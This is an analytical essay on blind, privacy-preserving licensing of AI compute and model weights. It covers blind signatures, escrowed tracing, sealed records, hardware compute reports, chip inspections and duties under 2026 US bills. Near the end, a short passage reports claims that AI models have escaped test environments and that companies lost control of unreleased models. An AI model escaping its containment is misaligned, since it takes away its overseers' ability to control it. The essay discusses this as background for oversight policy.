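A mix network hides who is communicating with whom. It passes encrypted packets of equal size through several servers, each of which waits a random time before forwarding them. Liao's design, funion, adapts mix networks for language models. The user stores an encrypted prompt on one server and sends a second server, which runs the model, permission to read it. The second server puts the answer in a new location, where the user collects it. The user picks the answer's release time in advance, so the delay doesn't show how hard the question was.

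Each prompt needs five round trips through the network, averaging 1.8 seconds each, so privacy adds about nine seconds. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a short exchange would take 13 seconds instead of four. A person could tolerate that, but an agent that makes a hundred calls in a row would take 15 minutes longer. The user's computer also has to send dummy packets all day, about 6.7 gigabytes in total, so that real ones don't stand out. Liao calculated these figures from published settings and had not yet built the system.

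That dummy traffic leaves room for about 50 prompts a minute, while the busiest customer in the traffic study sent up to 150 a second. Training would be worse, because uploading a terabyte of data at funion's normal rate would take about five months. The server that runs the model also reads every prompt, so its operator could still recognise an author from the text. To prevent that, a careful user would also need protected hardware.

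### An issuer that marks its licensees

A dishonest issuer could use a different key for each licensee and recognise their tokens later. In the small group modulo 23, suppose the issuer normally uses $k=7$ but uses $k=2$ for one company. The company sends 13 as before, receives $13^2\equiv 8$ and removes the blinding to get $8^9\equiv 9$. Its token is $H(x,9)$, whereas any other licensee's would be $H(x,2)$ for the same $x$. When someone spends the token, the issuer tries both keys, finds that only $k=2$ matches, and knows whose token it is, even though the blinding worked correctly.

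The proof of correct use exposes the switch only if the company holds the right public key, $y=8$. An issuer that had told the company its public key was $4^2=16$ could give a valid proof for that key. So every licensee has to check the proof against the same published key.

RSA blind signatures need no separate proof, because the licensee can check the signature against the published key. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a design in which people vouch anonymously for software agents, relies on this. Agents and websites both take each issuer's key from one public list, so an issuer can't give someone a key that no one else gets.

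The licensee still needs a genuine copy of the list. Davidson, Finkel and colleagues (2023), in *Key Consistency and Discovery*, point out that asking the issuer directly is useless if the issuer is cheating. They suggest comparing copies from several independent servers, fetching the key through an anonymity network, or recording every key in a public log that nobody can edit. A log helps only if people read it, and most software that could check the similar logs for website certificates accepts certificates without checking.

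An issuer could also publish a separate key for each client. An IETF draft on checking keys notes that this would pass every check if there were no limit on the number of keys. Changing keys too often has a similar effect, because a key that lasts one day covers only the licensees who made requests that day. Accepting tokens from several issuers can also split licensees into smaller groups. If five national authorities issue tokens and a host asks a licensee for one from each, which tokens it can provide places it in one of 32 groups.

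An AI authority with a few dozen licensees could solve most of this cheaply by printing a hash of each year's key in an official gazette. The licensees could then compare the hash by phone.

These checks work only if the licensee's own software is trustworthy. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski found that when a user's device or app is malicious, even an auditor who holds every private key cannot detect some attacks on Privacy Pass's unlinkability. A licensee that had to use an app supplied by the authority would therefore still have to trust the authority.

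## What auditors lose, and what can be restored

Frontier AI developers in the United States will soon have outside auditors. A White House body called the SI Force has given them until December 31, 2026 to hire some, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor investigating a stolen model or an illegal training run would probably want the licensing authority's log as well as the developer's own files. The log would hold much less if the authority had issued its rights blind:

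| Auditor's question | Ordinary log | Blind log |
|---|---|---|
| How many rights did each licensee receive? | The exact number | The exact number |
| Which model or job did a right serve? | The model, for a weights key; the chips but not the job, for a compute licence | Neither |
| Did several licensees pool their rights? | Clues, such as chips in the same building | Dates of requests only |
| Who leaked a model's key? | Everyone who opened that model | Everyone who opened any model |
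| Can the authority withdraw one unused right? | Yes, by its number | No, only everyone's at once |
| What did a licensee do before an incident? | Which models it opened, and when | How many requests it made, and when |
| Did the issuer make rights for itself? | Only if it recorded them | Only if it recorded them |

The count is still available because the authority checks each applicant's name before it answers. Suppose 40 companies hold licences, six of them have opened a certain model, and someone publishes the key to it. Investigators would get six names from an ordinary log and up to 40 from a blind one. Neither log would show which company leaked the key, because every licensee gets the same key.

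An authority can easily withdraw a right that has a readable number, at least where the verifier checks a list of cancelled ones. A blind authority doesn't know which tokens a banned company holds, so it has to retire its signing key, which cancels everyone's tokens. Other licensees could then identify themselves and exchange their unspent tokens for new ones. This would show how many tokens each had left but wouldn't expose their jobs, because an exchanged token is never used to run a job. The authority would accept no more tokens from each company than it had issued to that company, but an accomplice that had spent its own tokens could hand in the banned company's instead.

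### Twelve permits and one training run

Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Companies A, B and C each hold four permits for $10^{25}$ operations. Together they train one model, which takes

$$3\times 4\times 10^{25}=1.2\times 10^{26}\ \text{operations},$$

and they don't have it tested.

The blind log shows three companies with four permits each, and the dates they requested them. No company has enough permits to cross the threshold alone. The same entries would appear if the companies had run three separate jobs, or twelve small ones.

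An ordinary log also contains device numbers, which can give an auditor a lead, while a blind log gives none. If all twelve permits unlocked chips in one building in the same month, an auditor with a register of chip locations would have good reason to visit. The shared location would not prove anything, since three companies can rent space in the same data centre. The authority could ask applicants to describe their jobs, but they could lie.

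If the companies rent their chips, the cloud provider sees twelve permits arrive for one job but may have no duty to tell anyone. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's S.B. 53 put obligations only on model developers. California's defunct S.B. 1047 would have covered compute providers too.

The companies could also take turns. A trains the model with its four permits and passes the weights to B, which continues the training and passes them to C. No provider then sees more than $4\times 10^{25}$ operations. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, at least in its July version, would still cover the model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. The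 model would exceed that threshold when C used its third permit, but a limit on each company's permits would not reveal this, because the authority counts operations by company rather than by model.

A blind authority could catch pooling by companies with the same owner. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, reports that the bill would require large developers to disclose who ultimately owns them. The authority could then add up the permits of A, B and C if one parent owned all three, but it would still miss pooling by three independent companies.

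### Names that several parties can open

Digital cash had already raised the same worries. In 1992, von Solms and Naccache pointed out in *On blind signatures and perfect crimes* that blind signatures stop the authorities from connecting actions to people. A blackmailer could force a victim to withdraw blind-signed money from a bank, and nobody could recognise it later. A criminal could likewise force or bribe an approved company to request AI permits. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) describes how cryptographers responded with partially blind signatures, which have a visible part that works like a public tag, and fair blind signatures, which a trusted third party can trace.

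Stadler, Piveteau and Camenisch (1995), in *Fair Blind Signatures*, gave the third party the role of a judge. The judge takes no part in issuing signatures in their simplest design, but has a public key that others use to encrypt. Applied to licensing, with 40 copies of each request, it would work as follows:

1. The authority gives the request a session number. The licensee prepares 40 blinded copies of the request. Each contains the token's message and the session number, both encrypted so that only the judge can read them.
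2. The authority picks 20 copies at random, and the licensee removes the blinding from those. The authority checks that they contain the right session number. The token's message stays encrypted.
3. The authority signs the other 20 copies together, without seeing inside them.
4. The licensee removes the blinding. The finished token includes 20 encrypted session numbers.

To make an untraceable token, a licensee would have to put false session numbers in exactly the 20 copies that the authority doesn't check. The number of ways to choose 20 copies from 40 is

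$$\binom{40}{20}=137{,}846{,}528{,}820,$$

so the attempt succeeds about once in 138 billion times.

The judge can trace in two directions. The judge can decrypt a session number from a suspicious job's token, and the authority can use that number to look up who requested the token. The judge can also use the records of a banned company's requests to decrypt the messages of its tokens, so that hosts can refuse those tokens. The authority can therefore withdraw one company's rights without cancelling everyone's.

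Stadler and colleagues call this version inefficient. If each encrypted number took 256 bytes, a token would need more than 5 kilobytes, compared with 256 bytes for a plain RSA blind signature. The 33,600 tokens for a large training run would take nearly 200 megabytes, which a developer could probably tolerate. *Fair Blind Signatures without Random Oracles* (Fuchsbauer and Vergnaud, 2010) gave the first practical scheme with a security proof that doesn't treat a hash function as perfectly random. The scheme also traces in both directions.

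One judge who can trace everyone is a tempting target, so later designs divide the power. *VeilFL* (2026) does this for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without handing over their data. One group of officials can link a participant's actions, and a separate group can name the participant. Each participant has a secret $u$ and a handle $g^u$. It encrypts the handle with a random number $\rho$ and the linking group's public key $Y=g^y$:

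$$R=g^{\rho},\qquad S=g^{u}\,Y^{\rho}.$$

The linking group holds $y$ in shares, and enough members together can compute $S/R^{y}=g^u$.

Modulo 23, let $g=4$ and $y=5$, so $Y=12$. A licensee with $u=3$ has the handle $4^3\equiv 18$. If it picks $\rho=4$ for one token and $\rho=7$ for another, the tokens carry the pairs $(3,4)$ and $(8,12)$, which have nothing visible in common. The group that holds $y$ computes $4/3^5\equiv 18$ and $12/8^5\equiv 18$, so it learns that both tokens came from the same licensee, but not which one. The naming group has its own shared secret, say 6. It raises the handle to that power, gets $18^6\equiv 8$, and finds 8 beside a company's name in the issuer's directory.

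In *VeilFL*, honest members of the naming group act only after a set number of separate faults by the same participant. Each official must also prove that they used their registered share of the secret. A licensing authority would need each licensee to prove that the handle it encrypted is its real one, since a dishonest company could otherwise encrypt a random number.

This would settle the case of the twelve permits, provided the verifier had kept them. The linking group would find three handles with four permits each, which would show that three licensees had pooled their rights. A court could then decide whether to have them named. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) describes an earlier tag system in which the authority can publish a value that links all of one user's tags without naming the user. The user can compute the same value to prove or deny that a tag is theirs, so a company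 under suspicion could clear itself.

Finding who leaked a model's key takes a different method, because the key carries no handle. The licensee could encrypt its request to the tracing group, as $R=g^{\rho}$ and $S=H'(x)\,Y^{\rho}$, and prove that this contains the same $x$ as the blinded request. To test a stored request against the leaked model $x^*$, the group would pick a random power $z$ that no single member knew and compute

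$$\left(\frac{S}{H'(x^*)\,R^{y}}\right)^{z}=\left(\frac{H'(x)}{H'(x^*)}\right)^{z}.$$

As long as the group applies $z$ before it finishes decrypting, the result is 1 if the request was for the leaked model and a random-looking number otherwise. Cryptographers know this kind of test well, although nobody appears to have proposed it for model licences. It would give investigators the same six names as an ordinary log without showing what the other 34 companies had opened. But officials could reconstruct the ordinary log by running the test for every model on a public list.

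Unlike a plain blind token, an escrowed token contains an encrypted name, so it stays private only while the encryption holds. Anyone who stored such tokens and later broke the encryption, perhaps with a quantum computer, could trace all of them. An authority that wanted escrow for many years would need quantum-resistant encryption.

The officials may also misuse their power. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) quotes a 2001 design by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, who admitted that users had to trust the tracer and suggested dividing the role. The 2026 paper proposes that Chinese institutions split the knowledge of who runs an AI agent, but it relies on the separation between agencies, not on a cryptographic threshold. A government could presumably order its own agencies to cooperate. *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019)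 aims to make tracing auditable, which would at least discourage secret searches. A tracing system should also prevent officials from framing people, which Jakobsson and Yung made an explicit goal of their digital cash in *Revokable and Versatile Electronic Money*.

No form of escrow helps if a criminal forces the authority to skip it. Stadler and colleagues noted that a blackmailer could demand truly blind signatures, but left the problem unsolved.

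### Sealed records

An authority could instead store a hash commitment to each job's plan, the same kind that a licensee would make before a zero-knowledge proof. After an incident, a court would order the licensee to produce the plan and the random number used in the hash, and the authority would check that they match the commitment. Everyone else's plans would stay hidden, so honest licensees would lose very little privacy.

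The plan may still be false, since A, B and C could each describe a separate job. A company could also claim to have lost the random number, so the penalty for losing it would have to be as severe as the penalty for whatever the company might be hiding.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose sealing a record of a data centre's traffic rather than its owner's promises. Devices on every wire between the cluster and the outside world would hash everything that goes in or out. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. If A had sent a half-trained model to B over those wires, the devices would have hashed the transfer.

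Hashes alone would not stop an operator from hiding messages in signal timing or network packet headers, so a gateway would remove those channels. Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both the operator and the inspectors would have to trust, and use simple optical splitters to copy the signal. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

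The operator would have to keep its data for as long as an auditor might ask for it. A single 100-gigabit connection running at full speed carries about a petabyte a day, so an agreement would need a time limit or a way of choosing what to keep. The privacy risk is also higher than with a sealed plan, because a challenge may expose customers' prompts or training data to the checking facility.

### Counting in public

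None of these repairs stops an issuer from making rights for itself. One protection is to publish how many tokens the authority issued and how many the hosts accepted. Suppose that in one month the authority issues 40,000 tokens. Licensees spend 33,600 and let the other 6,400 expire. The issuer secretly makes 1,400 more for a favoured laboratory, which spends them all. The hosts report 35,000 spent tokens, fewer than the 40,000 issued, so nothing looks wrong. If licensees also report their expired tokens, the discrepancy appears:

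$$35{,}000+6{,}400-40{,}000=1{,}400.$$

Licensees can hand in their expired tokens as evidence, since nobody can use them any more. The calculation shows that somebody made extra tokens, but not whether it was the issuer or someone who had stolen its key. It also reveals how many tokens each licensee left unspent, unless a separate auditor collects the reports and publishes only the total.

The published records have to be hard to alter. *Aegon* (2026) proposes a public ledger for a different kind of licence, one that lets AI companies use web content. It uses a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes that final hash. A licensee can check that an entry is present among a million with about 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes. *Aegon* is a design without a working prototype, and part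 of its enforcement relies on contracts. A blind authority's ledger would be simpler, because it would only need to record how many tokens each licensee received. Auditors would still have to check that every licensee on it was a real company, because otherwise the issuer could record its extra tokens under an invented name.

A dishonest issuer will find it harder to make extra tokens if it can't sign alone. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes credentials from issuers that share a signing key, much as several key servers can share $k$. If three of five issuers had to cooperate to sign, three would have to be corrupt to make extra tokens.

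### Reports from the machines

The most direct way to detect pooling is to have the machines report how much computing went into each model. The signed measurements that O'Gara and colleagues describe could do this without exposing the weights. Protected software could attach a running total to the weights. When A finished, its machines would sign a certificate containing the total, $4\times 10^{25}$, and a hash of the weights. B's machines would check that certificate before continuing, then sign a new one for $8\times 10^{25}$. C's machines would reach $1.1\times 10^{26}$ with the third permit and report that a model had crossed the threshold. The report need not name any company until a regulator asked.

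B might remove A's certificate and present the weights as new. To prevent this, the software would have to create the starting weights itself and treat any others as having an unknown history. Inspectors could also ask to replay part of the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves copies of the weights during training and a verifier repeats some of the steps. This would show the verifier the weights and training data from those steps, so replays are better kept for serious suspicions.

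Companies might leave some jobs out of their reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing the certificates with the total time that all the chips were running. If a developer runs 20,000 chips nonstop for 30 days, it has to account for 14.4 million chip-hours. Certificates for 13.9 million leave 500,000 unexplained, the equivalent of about 700 chips running all month. At roughly $4\times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip, the missing time amounts to $7\times 10^{23}$ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. An auditor could ignore a gap of that size in one month, but not if it recurred for years.

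This check requires a trustworthy count of the chips and a meter that cannot count the same work twice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a separate "guarantee processor" that would do the metering and erase its secrets if anyone broke into it. It could also support claims that certain work was not done, because the known jobs would account for all the computing. According to the survey, the approach still needs research and development.

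For hosted models, part of this already exists. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure runs language models in protected machines and publishes a policy that lists the approved model, software and system prompt. Anyone can check that the machine complies. But a report that named the model on every job would reveal much of what blind issuance had hidden. An authority that wanted to audit jobs and also keep them private would have to accept narrow answers, such as whether a job was above a threshold.

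### Sending inspectors

Signed reports rely on assumptions about how many chips there are and whether anyone has altered them, which inspectors can check. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends tracking who owns data-centre chips and inspecting them where necessary. As an early step, it suggests casings that show lasting marks when opened. It estimates that leading firms could add adequate physical security in 18 months to four years.

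A sample is usually enough to catch tampering on a large scale. If a company has unlocked 100 of its 20,000 chips and inspectors examine 500 at random, the chance that they miss all 100 is about

$$\left(1-\frac{500}{20{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 0.08.$$

They therefore have a 92% chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 unlocked chips, a miss would be practically impossible.

Inspectors could also compare the chips' meters with the authority's counts. If A's building had used $1.2\times 10^{26}$ operations and A had received only four permits, A would have to explain where it got the other eight. This works even when the permits are blind. However, inspectors walking through a building may see equipment, screens and staff unrelated to the question, and a rival government's inspectors could learn a great deal from them. Visits are the most intrusive of these repairs, but they affect only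 the sites inspected.

### How much should an authority see?

People who favour privacy-preserving hardware worry about governments as well as AI companies. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless controls could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and they want to protect trade secrets. They also think a government might have less reason to ban chip exports if it knew what the exported chips were doing. CNAS argues that chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because the user can make a claim and use the hardware to prove it. Under both proposals, the authority would still learn something.

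The opposing camp wants customers identified. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that cloud companies verify their largest AI customers, much as banks do. It argues that this would warn governments of major advances and allow more targeted restrictions, for instance on organisations under US export sanctions. RAND, using a game-theoretic model cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends combining such checks with methods that detect computing. The pooling example supports this view, because the provider is often the only party that sees twelve permits arrive together, and a blind authority would depend on it to report them.

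Others want people inside the companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits, complaining that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Announcing the SAFE AI Act outline in November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

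Those incidents are a strong argument for evaluators but a weaker one against blind licensing. When a model escapes from a test, a readable licence log shows that its developer had chips and permission to use them. Investigators would know that anyway, and they need the developer's internal records. The case against blind licensing is much stronger for smuggled chips, leaked keys and pooled permits, because a readable log can provide the first lead.

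Evaluators also weaken one argument for blindness, because a company that already shows its unreleased models to government staff has less left to hide from a government licensing office. A stolen log and an issuer partly run by rival governments would still be dangers.

### Duties in the 2026 bills

A blind issuer could perform some of the duties in the bills before Congress, help with others, and do nothing for the rest. The FRONTIER entries below follow the July summary, which Trahan has since revised.

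| Duty | Bill | What a blind issuer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Register large developers | FRONTIER | Check that applicants have registered |
| Identify models above $10^{26}$ operations | FRONTIER | Little without reports from the machines |
| Limit the inputs to AI development | SAFE | Limit each company's total computing, but not each model's |
| Approve a model before release | MONITOR | Enforce the decision, but not make it |
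| Block a dangerous model | All three | Refuse new keys to it, but not recall old ones |
| Open records to independent verifiers | FRONTIER | Supply counts and dates only |
| Report safety incidents | FRONTIER | Nothing; the developer has to report |
| Test models inside the company | SAFE | Nothing; evaluators have to do it |

The closest match is in the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Computing power is an obvious input, and a blind issuer can ration it by company. A blind issuer could also serve as what *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls a pause button. Under that proposal, an authority would renew or refuse compute licences based on current risks, an operator's legal status and its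 compliance with safety rules. The authority could judge all three without seeing what each licence was for.

Approving a model is different, because the approver has to know which model it is. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations for the evaluations. Under MONITOR, the regulator could put each approved model on a public list, and the blind issuer could require a zero-knowledge proof that a requested file was on it. If the government later blocked a model, it would remove the entry, and new requests for that file would fail. Licensees that had already opened the weights could keep using them unless the hardware forced them to renew.

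Blind tokens would also delay blocking a whole company. The July version of FRONTIER lets the Commerce Department suspend a developer's work on a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that had just received a month's supply of blind tokens could keep using them for 30 of those days unless the authority cancelled everyone's tokens. Cloud providers could refuse a developer they knew by name, but the developer's own chips would still accept its tokens. The government would then depend on the bill's fines, which the Office of Rep. Trahan puts at up to \$10 million per violation per day, and on inspectors who could tell whether the chips were still running.
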